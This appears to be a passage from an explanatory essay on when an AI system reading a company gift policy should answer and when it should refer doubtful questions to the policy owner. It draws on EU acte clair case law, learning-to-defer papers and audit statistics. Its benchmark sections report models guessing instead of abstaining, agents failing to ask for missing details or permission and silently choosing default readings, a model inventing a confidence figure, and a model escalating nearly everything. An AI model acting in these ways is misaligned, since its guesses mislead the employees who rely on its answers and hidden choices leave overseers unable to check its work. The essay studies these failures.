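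When the researchers stated a threshold in the prompt, GPT-4o followed it only loosely. It declined half the time at a calibrated confidence of 80%, even when the prompt told it to answer above 46%. Gemma 3 almost never abstained under the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had another model write 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A company that wants a threshold of 95% should therefore extract a confidence score and apply the threshold in its own software.

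Abstaining more also didn't make GPT-4o much more accurate. In the version without a stated threshold, the prompt warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of all the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it would otherwise have repeated its earlier answers, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, and in a company those would be unnecessary referrals.

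The choice of score also matters, because stated confidence, often the only score available from a commercial model, seems to measure readiness to give an answer more than the evidence for it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted that later decision much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that did not reason before answering, the AUROC for picking out right answers was 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. In four reasoning models, the ratings also predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness.

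### Guessing rates in late 2026

More recent models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

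The figures for Claude and Gemini in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
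| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 15% of all questions. A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a model can achieve one by declining almost everything it finds difficult. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%. The rate has to be read together with accuracy, just as an error rate has to be read together with coverage.

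Rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, so a developer can evidently reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to compare with GPT-6 Astra's 51% because the firm changed the questions in October.

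All these rates concern facts, such as who won a prize, not readings of rules. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the benchmark in October, it revised the questions that had turned out to be ambiguous. That makes sense in a test of knowledge, but a clarity score is meant to detect such questions. A model that reliably declines when it doesn't know a fact could still confidently misread "supplier" in Case C.

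## Learning when to refer a question to the policy owner

A confidence threshold reflects how likely the system is to be wrong, but it applies the same penalty every time the system asks someone else. The person asked may also be wrong, or may be better at some questions than others. In *learning to defer*, developers use examples of a particular expert's past decisions to train a system to choose between answering a case and passing it to that expert.

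### Training a system around an expert

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) explain the idea with a model that detects skin cancer. The model is bad at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

Their training objective adds up the losses from whichever of the two decides each case:

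total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss]

Here *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. The objective for an ordinary threshold has the same form, with a constant in place of the expert's loss. In the more flexible version, a neural network produces both an answer and a probability of passing the case on. During training, the software randomly passes each case on with that probability, then adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. The network learns to pass on the cases that the expert handles better.

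Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second neural network as the expert. In one experiment they made the expert unreliable for some people, such as younger defendants, by reversing 30% of its predictions about them. This made the expert less accurate overall than the model, but the best combined systems still outperformed both because they referred more cases from the group where the expert was reliable. However, the simulated expert had the unusual advantage of also knowing whether defendants had gone on to commit a violent crime, which partly gave away the answer.

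Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simpler way to train such a system, by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. Every training case rewards the system for giving a high probability to the right answer. If the expert also got the case right, it rewards a high probability for "defer" as well. Let *e* be the expert's chance of being right in a given case. With enough data, the probabilities settle at

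probability of an answer = (chance that the answer is right) ÷ (1 + e)

probability of "defer" = e ÷ (1 + e)

The system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the system's own best answer. Suppose a gift has a 70% chance of being forbidden. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the system scores "forbidden" at 0.37, "allowed" at 0.16 and "defer" at 0.47, so it defers. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the score for "defer" falls to 0.38 and the score for "forbidden" rises to 0.44, so the system answers "forbidden".

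In a test on photographs, a simulated annotator labeled 95.2% correctly. A system that learned when to refer photographs to the annotator reached 96.3% overall, answering about half the cases itself with 99.2% accuracy. An alternative that trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with the annotator's reached only 95.1%, slightly less than the annotator alone. The same alternative did more harm in detecting offensive tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets, and the simulated expert's was only 3 points higher, but combining them produced a gap of 44.9 points. A company should therefore test the model and the expert together, because good results for each don't guarantee a good combined result.

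### The cost rule

The head of compliance is the expert on the gift policy, and her rulings are authoritative. If she is always right, *e* is 1 and Mozannar and Sontag's basic rule defers every question to her. Madras and colleagues prove that when the expert's loss is the same in every case, learning to defer is equivalent to using a threshold with a fixed penalty for asking. For a policy owner, then, the main thing left to decide is how large that penalty should be.

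Let *p* be the chance that she would rule differently from the system, *L* the loss from a wrong reading and *r* the cost of asking. In these terms, Chow's rule tells the system to refer the question when

p × L > r

If asking costs $50, the cutoff for *p* is 1% when a wrong reading would cost $5,000, and 25% when it would cost $200. If a wrong reading would cost less than $50, the system should never ask.

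Learning to defer becomes useful again if the system can ask someone other than the policy owner. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) shows that asking an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee, which here is the cost of the expert's time. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of being wrong about a gift. A purchasing manager has a 5% chance of being wrong and costs $20 to ask, while the head of compliance, who owns the policy, has no chance of being wrong and costs $50. If an error costs $200, asking the manager reduces the expected loss by $30 and asking the head of compliance reduces it by $40. Only the manager's reduction exceeds the cost of asking, so the system should ask the manager. If an error costs $1,000, the net savings are $130 for the manager and $150 for the head of compliance, so the system should ask the head of compliance.

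People seem to weigh their uncertainty together with the consequences of a mistake when deciding whether to ask for clarification. In the experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people asked more clarifying questions when they were more uncertain, especially when acting without asking could have bad consequences. A model based on expected regret explained their choices better than models that left out either factor.

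The cost of asking also depends on how many questions are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of delay to the rule. Suppose the head of compliance answers one question a day and each waiting question costs $5 a day. A tenth question in the queue then adds $50 in waiting costs, which doubles the cost of asking to $100 and raises the cutoff for a $200 error from 25% to 50%.

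*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person to answer their questions. It proves that ranking questions one agent at a time can't be optimal in general, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the others. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method of comparing tasks in pairs had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

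### Why acte clair ignores the stakes

*Cilfit still fits* lists three exceptions to the duty to refer, and none depends on how much money is at stake. A top court that has a reasonable doubt about a relevant and unsettled question must refer it, even in a dispute over a small customs charge. The top court also can't use a backlog at the court in Luxembourg as a reason to decide the question itself, because a backlog delays the answer but doesn't make the provision clearer.

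The cost rule can also be stricter than acte clair, which lets a court decide a clear question itself however much depends on it. If a wrong reading would cost $1 million and asking costs $50, the system must ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.005%, so it would have to refer questions whose answers no competent reader seriously doubts.

The case for the cost rule is that the policy owner's time is limited. If she spends an afternoon on $110 fruit baskets, she has less time for a contract worth millions. Most employees would also prefer a quick answer that is probably right to waiting three days for a certain one. The case for acte clair is that the answer to a small dispute can settle how the rule is read in many larger ones. The loss from a wrong answer is also hard to estimate, and it may fall on someone who had no say in the estimate. A wrong answer about a $120 pair of tickets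 may cost the company almost nothing but leave the employee with a disciplinary record.

Counting later cases in the cost rule removes part of the disagreement. If the system would otherwise repeat the same misreading in *n* similar cases, asking once avoids all *n* losses, and the cutoff falls to *r* ÷ (*nL*).

| Loss from each wrong reading | Cutoff for one case | Cutoff if the ruling settles ten cases |
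|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25% | 2.5% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| $5,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

A system that answers every employee applies the same readings many times, so the right-hand column is usually more realistic. For common questions, the cost rule then requires nearly as much certainty as acte clair, but the two still conflict for a rare question with little at stake. A company may reasonably let its system answer such a question, but the log should record that the rule was doubtful and the stakes were small. An entry calling the rule clear would be false and could mislead whoever handles the next case.

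### How often AI agents ask

To follow the cost rule, a system must estimate *p* well and act on that estimate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested both abilities in eight models. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate the case to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate predictions were for cases of that kind.

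The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or escalate ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. By the fitted line, Llama would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models behaved as if overconfident in 66% of the conditions tested.

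Telling a model that an error was four times as bad as escalating, so that it should escalate when it was less than 75% likely to be right, helped mainly when the model could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini made the better choice 64.7% of the time with neither the ratio nor extended reasoning, and 87.1% with both. A small Qwen model trained on worked examples of the calculation made the better choice almost 100% of the time, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But it had learned only to compare *pL* with *r*, not to estimate *p*, so when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it invented one and its score fell to about 84%.

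Agents often fail to ask because they don't notice that anything is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could recover a detail by asking a simulated person the right question. The table gives the results for the database tasks, where a task counts as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

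| Model | Completed with all details | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The completion rates understate how well the agents asked, because missing a single gap meant failing the task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, will find all four in only 14% of attempts. Still, the best of these models missed more than a third of the gaps. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

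Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for a relevant question and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Without that further reward, asking raises the expected score whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the reward itself sets a threshold for when to ask. The model improved at both asking and completing tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

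Prompts give less precise control over when a system asks. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a prompt that encouraged questions made data-science agents ask more about ambiguous tasks, but also about fully specified ones. A prompt that discouraged questions reduced them for both kinds of task, and the agents often chose a default interpretation without mentioning it. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent reached 64.9% of its checkpoints when it could consult a supervisor, compared with 56% when the person was an executive it should interrupt only if necessary. A company that tells its system the head of compliance is busy may therefore get fewer questions and more wrong answers.

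Agents also ask less when they are doing a task than when they are judging one. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on scenarios such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time when it was shown a proposed action and picked a response, but only 4.2% of the time when it had to carry out the same tasks with software tools. All ten models asked less often when acting. The two versions differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. But a company that tests its system by asking "Should you refer this?" may overestimate how often the system will refer questions in practice.

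When Pochampally instead gave three of the models an explicit written rule for when to ask, they were 97.3% to 100% accurate. This result favors putting a referral rule, such as "refer every question about a bidder", in the policy or the software wherever the company can state it exactly.

### What a ruling does to the training labels

Learning to defer assumes that each case has a right answer before anyone consults the expert. The expert is a second predictor of that answer, perhaps a better one, and the training data records how often each predictor is right. For example, whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on the radiologist's diagnosis. But when the head of compliance rules that the two concert tickets in Case B count as one gift, her ruling can make that true.

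Madras and colleagues' system learned to avoid an expert whose predictions were often wrong for certain people. A company system can't treat its policy owner that way, because her rulings aren't predictions that it can mark as wrong. If she forbids a pair of tickets in March and allows an identical pair in April, the system should show her both rulings and ask which one stands. She can still be wrong about facts, for example by misreading a $900 watch as a $90 one, and the system should point that out too.

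Training data usually doesn't show these differences. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers under a written policy. The policy lets passengers with the cheapest tickets upgrade their cabin, and lets passengers in higher classes change their flights. It doesn't address whether someone may upgrade in order to change a flight. The benchmark nevertheless recorded one annotator's reading as the single right answer for each task. A later version separately fixed two tasks involving this gap, permitting the maneuver in one and refusing it in the other.

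GPT-5 succeeded on 32.1% of attempts at the seven tasks affected by such gaps and 64.5% of attempts at the rest. Cao attributes the difference mainly to the labels, because the strongest model had the largest drop. Seven tasks are few, but the contradictory fixes show a clear risk in training a system on similar labels. The system would learn to guess the annotator's preference, and its errors would look like failures to understand the policy.

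A policy owner has the authority that the annotator lacked, but using her rulings as ordinary labels also causes problems. If her ruling on the tickets in Case B changes the rule, training the system to treat earlier answers of "allowed" as mistakes would teach it to misread the old text. A label of "forbidden" also teaches the system to answer confidently, even though the case needed a ruling because the text was unclear. The system may then become more confident about other combined gifts she has never considered.

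The company can avoid much of this if the head of compliance records, with each ruling, the date, her reason, and whether she thought the existing text already settled the question or she was settling it herself. Cases she thought the text settled can train the system to read the rule. Cases she settled herself should train it to refer similar questions to her, and those rulings should go into a record that the system can search and cite.

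### Reusing past rulings

Such a record gives the company its own version of acte éclairé. In Case C, the system can cite the ruling on bidders even if a panel shown only the gift rule would unanimously allow the dinner.

Models appear to follow an ambiguous policy well once its ambiguities are settled. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) had four models handle 400 simulated product return requests under Amazon's ambiguous return policy. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. Some of the disagreement was random, since one model agreed with itself only 28.6% of the time. There were also seven possible outcomes. When the researchers supplied a fixed rule for each ambiguity, the models' policy adherence scores rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Those scores measure how well the policy supports an answer, so they don't show how much the disagreement between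 models fell.

The harder problem is deciding how far a ruling extends. A ruling on one bidder's dinner plainly covers another bidder's lunch, but less clearly covers a meal from a firm that lost its bid last month or one that is still deciding whether to bid. In those cases the system has to interpret the ruling as well as the rule, and should ask if the answer is doubtful. Asking a more general question in the first place can prevent some of this doubt. "May she accept these tickets?" produces an answer about two tickets, while "Do gifts offered together to an employee and a spouse count as one?" produces an answer that the system can reuse. Cao likewise argues that one clarifying sentence in a policy would settle later cases that separate fixes leave open.

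A short reply should also be enough to resolve the question. In Pochampally's tests, the agent acted on a simple "yes" after 97.5% of plain requests for permission, but after only 65.0% of questions that offered an alternative. A head of compliance who replies "yes" to "Should I forbid the tickets, or do they count separately?" hasn't told the system which option to follow.

A system that isn't sure whether a ruling exists should search for one before asking, but not indefinitely. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures. If *g* is the chance that the record contains the answer and *a* is the chance that one search finds it when it does, then

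chance of success = g × a × (1 − a)^k ÷ [1 − g + g × (1 − a)^k]

With *g* at 50% and *a* at 60%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance, so after two failures the AI should probably ask the policy owner.

The European procedure makes some repeated questions quicker to answer. Under Article 99 of its Rules of Procedure, the Court of Justice of the European Union may reply by reasoned order when a question is identical to one it has already decided, when existing case law clearly supplies the answer, or when the answer admits no reasonable doubt. The head of compliance could reply "Yes, same as the May ruling" in a few seconds. If that lowers the cost of asking from $50 to $5, the cutoff for a $200 error falls from 25% to 2.5%, which makes it worthwhile for the system to check whether an old ruling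 applies.

### Confident mistakes that nobody sees

If the head of compliance sees only the questions the system refers, she never learns about the ones it answers confidently but wrongly. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. Nobody can observe whether a defendant jailed before trial would have returned to court if released, so a program trained on the defendants whom judges released may be wrong about the ones they detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes such a program as estimating the outcome *given that a person selected the case*, which may differ from the outcome in general.

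Suppose a company's system receives 10,000 questions a year, refers 1,000 to the policy owner and answers the other 9,000. In 180 of those answers, it wrongly allows bidders' dinners, each time with a confidence of 0.99. Its error rate on answered questions is 2%, but the company can't detect this from the policy owner's rulings, which cover only the 1,000 referred questions. If the company retrains the system on those rulings, the system will improve on doubtful questions but keep allowing the dinners.

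Saketos and colleagues address part of this problem by having the system start out pessimistic. Their algorithm groups questions by confidence level and assumes that its accuracy at each level is zero until rulings show otherwise. It refers questions from a level until a cautious lower limit on its accuracy passes the threshold from the cost rule. Over 10,000 questions, if all *n* rulings so far have matched the system's answers, that limit is

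lower limit on accuracy = e^(−11.43/n)

where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Ignoring the queue, the algorithm would need 40 matching rulings in a row to start answering when an error costs $200 and asking costs $50. When an error costs $5,000, it would need about 1,140. A less cautious system could get a few early questions right by luck, stop asking, and never receive the rulings that would correct its estimate.

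The algorithm assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Once it starts answering questions at a given level instead of referring them, it can't detect that the policy owner has changed her mind or that employees are asking about new kinds of gifts.

### Auditing a random sample of answers

The remedy is to send the policy owner some questions that the system would otherwise answer, chosen at random regardless of confidence. If a share *w* of all answers is wrong, the chance that an audit of *n* answers includes at least one of them is

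1 − (1 − w)^n

| Share of answers that are wrong | 50 audits | 100 audits | 300 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |

If 2% of answers are wrong, auditing 149 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bidders' dinners. The audits cost $7,450 at $50 each, while 180 errors cost $36,000 at $200 each. Finding one error can be enough, because the head of compliance can then rule on bidders in general and the company can search its log for the other dinners.

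An audit also estimates the error rate. If four of 200 audited answers are wrong, the estimate is 2%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. Even when a small audit finds no errors, the true rate could be well above zero. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers checked the 40 items a model was least confident about and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed all 24 random items, but by the calculation used earlier for identical answers, up to 12% of the remaining items could still have been wrong.

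The company can audit answers about expensive gifts more often if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it audits 1% of 8,000 answers about cheap gifts and finds one error in 80, then audits 10% of 1,000 answers about expensive gifts and finds three errors in 100. Each error in the first group stands for 100 answers and each in the second for ten, so the estimated total is 130 errors in 9,000 answers, or 1.4%. Without this correction, dividing four errors by 180 audits would give 2.2%. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) develops this approach for company accounts. Its method selects transactions at random, using an AI system's predictions to weight the selection, and stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

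Reviewing only doubtful cases gives people no chance to notice a system's confident mistakes. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool that ranks job applicants and used to suggest the most uncertain CVs for human review. Its developers changed it to rotate through all four score ranges, drawing from the middle two twice as often as from the highest and lowest. Reviewers can now catch some confident mistakes, although a fixed rotation doesn't support the same calculations as a random sample.

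Audits use the time that automation was supposed to save. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points out that the reviewers' workload includes audits of automated cases as well as the cases left for people. In the gift example, 180 audits would raise the head of compliance's workload from 1,000 questions a year to 1,180, which seems a reasonable increase for learning about the other 9,000.

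The policy owner should rule on each audited question before seeing the system's answer, so that it doesn't influence her. She should also note whether the text settled the question, so that a lucky guess about Case B doesn't count as a success.

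## Whether agreement shows that a reading is obvious

The policy owner's rulings show which of a system's past answers were right, and her notes show which questions she thought the text already settled. A system facing a new question has neither. It has a clarity score, which usually measures agreement, and the case for relying on that score is a short argument:

- An obvious reading leads competent interpreters to agree.
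- A panel's answers show what competent interpreters would say.
- High agreement in a panel is therefore good evidence that a reading is obvious.

Even if obvious readings always produce agreement, agreement does little to show that a reading is obvious if other readings often produce it too. The argument must also assume that readings that aren't obvious rarely produce agreement.

Suppose 60 of 100 questions about the gift policy have an obvious answer, and a panel is unanimous on 57 of those 60. If it is also unanimous on 16 of the other 40, then 57 of its 73 unanimous readings, or 78%, are obvious. If it is unanimous on only four of the 40, the share rises to 93%. The panel does equally well on the questions with obvious answers in both cases, so a company that tests it only on such questions can't learn how likely a unanimous reading is to be obvious.

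### Obvious readings that somebody disputes

Competent people sometimes dispute an obvious reading because they are in a hurry, misread a figure or have money at stake. In almost every lawsuit, one party argues against the reading the court adopts. If any disagreement meant that a reading was not obvious, the doctrine of acte clair would hardly ever apply.

Maastricht University's *The "Acte Clair Doctrine"* similarly argues that the *CILFIT* criteria, taken literally, leave the exception virtually meaningless, because there is so little chance that every court in the Union will be free of doubt. Suppose a provision is so clear that each of 27 top courts, one per member state, has a 98% chance of finding it clear. If their errors are independent, all 27 will find it clear only 58% of the time.

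The statistical approach could require high agreement, such as 95%, instead of unanimity. This would allow for occasional mistakes, but it would also count a correct dissent as a mistake. In Case C, suppose only one employee in a panel of 20 knows that the head of compliance has always treated bidders as suppliers. The other 19 can still meet the 95% threshold by agreeing on the wrong answer.

A company can deal with carelessness more directly by mixing control questions into its survey, such as whether a $900 watch is over the limit, and excluding anyone who gets one wrong. Someone who misreads one question in five has an 11% chance of passing ten control questions, compared with 90% for someone who misreads one in a hundred. The remaining dissent then deserves more attention. Control questions don't screen out self-interest, because an employee who hopes to keep two concert tickets can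 still answer honestly about other people's watches.

### How EU law treats conflicting decisions

The Court of Justice has never treated conflicting decisions as enough by themselves to show that a reading is not obvious. In *Intermodal Transports* (2005), a customs authority in another member state had classified similar goods differently from how the national court proposed to classify them. The Court held that the national court had to take particular care but could still find its own reading obvious.

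Two judgments that the Court of Justice delivered on the same day in September 2015 seem to conflict. In one, *X and van Dijk*, a lower Dutch court and the Dutch Supreme Court were hearing similar social security cases. The lower court had referred its question to the Court of Justice, and the Supreme Court asked whether it could decide the same point alone. The Court of Justice held that the Supreme Court had to bear the lower court's reference in mind, but could still find the point clear and decide it without waiting for the answer.

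The other judgment, *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, concerned the closure of Air Atlantis, a charter airline, in 1993. The CJEU's press release, *The Portuguese State will have to pay compensation* (2015), sets out the facts. Ninety-seven people lost their jobs, and the main shareholder, TAP, took over four of the airline's aircraft and some of its flights and staff. The workers' claim depended on whether this was a "transfer of a business" under an EU directive. A labor court found that it was, but an appeal court set that judgment aside. In 2009 Portugal's Supreme Court ruled against the workers and saw no material doubt that would require a reference.

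The Court of Justice repeated that contradictory decisions don't by themselves create a duty to refer. But it held that the Portuguese Supreme Court should have referred the question, because lower courts had reached conflicting decisions and the concept had frequently caused difficulty in several member states. It also found that there had been a transfer, so the Supreme Court had been wrong on a point it considered free of material doubt.

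*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021* describes the two judgments as hard to reconcile, since in both cases courts in one country had read the same provisions differently. Bobek considered one possible explanation, that the Dutch disagreement was confined to the Netherlands while the uncertainty over transfers extended across the Union. A company could use the same distinction to interpret a survey, since disagreement in every department suggests that the rule itself is unclear, while disagreement within only one may reflect a local habit.

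Bobek traced the inconsistency to the phrase "reasonable doubt", which might describe a judge's state of mind or the state of the law. Nobody else can check whether a judge is truly convinced, so he proposed replacing subjective doubt with objective divergence in the case law. A top court would have to refer a question only if it was a general question of interpretation, had more than one reasonably possible answer, and had not been settled by the Court's existing judgments. The aim would be to keep interpretation uniform across the Union rather than to ensure a correct result in every case.

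His proposal shares the main attraction of a statistical test, which is that anyone can check the result, in this case by looking up conflicting judgments. Its weakness for AI is that a new provision has no case law, and a single system that answers every employee consistently produces no conflicting readings, even if it badly misreads the rule. A company that waited for its only model to contradict itself might never refer anything. A panel is an attempt to simulate the disagreement that would otherwise come from other courts.

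The Court of Justice did not adopt the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust* (2021) concludes that the Court largely kept its strict approach. A national top court may still decline to refer a question when, in the summary by LexisPSL (2021), other readings are "possible but not sufficiently plausible". It judges plausibility itself, looking particularly at the provision's context and purpose. Conflicting decisions require it to be more vigilant, but it can still decide alone. Disagreement therefore prompts the court to examine the merits of the rival reading, which it can't judge by counting votes.

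Bobek's opinion also describes *Commission v France*, a 2018 judgment about a tax question that France's Council of State had decided without referring it to the Court of Justice. The Council had distinguished an earlier judgment about British legislation. The Court reached a different interpretation, and inferred from this that the Council could not have ruled out reasonable doubt at the time. A company could apply the same inference to its clarity scores. Each time the head of compliance contradicts a confident reading, the company would count both a wrong answer and a failure to detect doubt. This is a little harsh, since she may have changed her mind or misread the facts. A reading that matches her ruling also doesn't show that the rule was clear, because it may have been a lucky guess.

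### Whose disagreement counts

*Arguing with Friends* (2018), by William Baude and Ryan Doerfler, draws on philosophical work about disagreement between equally capable people to consider what a judge should infer when a colleague dissents. In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become less confident, because either could have made the mistake. But if one gets $450, more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that the friend made the mistake. Someone who says that a $900 watch is under a $100 limit has made the same kind of error.

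Baude and Doerfler argue that judges should give significant weight to dissent from methodological "friends", meaning colleagues who interpret law in broadly the same way. A judge who follows the literal text learns little when a colleague who emphasizes purpose disagrees, because she already knew their methods differ. But when another literalist disagrees, she has reason to doubt that the text is as plain as she thought.

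On one account of EU law, all the top courts should be friends in this sense. Petrić (2021), in *How to Make a Unicorn*, argues that under the "equally obvious" requirement, national judges must act as EU courts when they interpret EU law, considering its wording, context and purpose as the Court of Justice would, whatever their habits with national law. If they all do so, a difference in method can't explain a conflict between two courts' readings, and each court has good reason to take the other's seriously.

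Choosing interpreters for their method or skill risks circularity. If a company defines a competent interpreter as someone who recognizes what its rules plainly mean, obvious readings will produce agreement by definition, because anyone who disagrees loses their place on the panel. Christensen's answer is to judge people's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed question, which for the gift policy could be training, experience or accuracy on other cases. This avoids the circularity, but the claim that obvious readings produce agreement then becomes empirical, and surveys might refute it.

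EU law counts the top courts as interpreters because of their place in the judicial system, even if some of their judges rarely deal with EU law. A company could likewise decide, before any question arises, that the relevant interpreters are compliance staff and buyers with at least two years' experience. The choice would still affect every score, but nobody could change it afterwards to make a favored reading look obvious.

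### Agreement on readings that are not obvious

The assumption that other readings rarely produce agreement is the weakest part of the argument. As the panel at 0.6 showed, interpreters can vote unanimously even when each only slightly favors the same reading. The best reply is that the vote hid their uncertainty, and that sampling answers or collecting the probabilities themselves would reveal it. If nine models with that slight preference each produce one random answer at a temperature of 1, all nine will match only about 1% of the time. Neither method helps when the models show no uncertainty, as in *Paulson*, where the model confidently contradicted the court's reading.

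People can also agree about something that took them a lot of work. Anyone who divides 8,051 by enough numbers will find that it is 83 times 97 and so not prime, but hardly anyone would call this obvious. This kind of agreement may be enough for acte clair. *CILFIT* requires a court to consider context, purpose and differences between languages before it finds a provision clear, so a court can work hard and still end up with no reasonable doubt. Only doubt that remains after this work should prevent a finding of clarity. A survey should therefore ask about remaining doubt instead of measuring how quickly people answer.

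The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a legal question can have a right answer even if experts disagree and neither side can prove its case to the other. If so, the text and purpose of the gift rule might already determine whether the two tickets in Case B count together, even though careful employees are evenly divided. His view is a good reason not to conclude, just because people disagree, that the policy owner is free to invent an answer. But it doesn't entitle an interpreter who is sure of the answer to decide alone, because acte clair requires the reading to be obvious to others as well as correct.

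In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin also distinguished agreement by convention from agreement in conviction. People agree by convention when others' acceptance of a view is an essential part of their reason for accepting it, and in conviction when each would hold the view anyway. If 20 employees say that business meals don't count as gifts, they may have decided this separately, or 19 may be repeating what one manager told them. The vote count is the same, but in the second case the company has learned little more than the manager's opinion. Separately trained models don't copy one another's answers in this way, but their errors are correlated, so their agreement provides less independent support.

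### Models in place of competent interpreters

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, illustrate what they call the epistemic gap with a survey that asks breakfast-cereal consumers for the surface temperature of the sun. A large sample and a careful protocol would make the result repeatable, but the survey would still measure opinion, not temperature. They argue that a model's interpretations are invalid in the same way if its predictions of text don't match how the relevant community uses language. A panel of models could therefore agree very consistently and still show only the models' habits.

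However, the way employees use the word "gift" partly determines its ordinary meaning at their company, whereas cereal consumers' opinions don't affect the sun's temperature. Surveying employees is therefore a sensible way to study that meaning, and the company can check a panel of models against the results. The panel may fail that check, but the survey is a proper standard for comparison. This defense of surveys doesn't extend to what the policy owner has decided, because employees' beliefs about bidders don't affect her past rulings.

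Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) make an objection in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that applies even when models are consistent. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people would normally debate and justify its meaning. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue under a law against books depicting "sex acts".

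They accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and that people and institutions also resolve ambiguity all the time. But they see three differences with models: a single model can apply the same choice to a vast number of questions, users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and there is often no recognizable procedure for contesting it. A system that refers doubtful questions restores some of that procedure, but only for the ambiguities it detects.

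One risk is monoculture, in which different models resolve the same ambiguous expression in the same way. A panel of these models would show high agreement. The clarity score would then be most misleading on questions where their shared reading hides a real difference of opinion.

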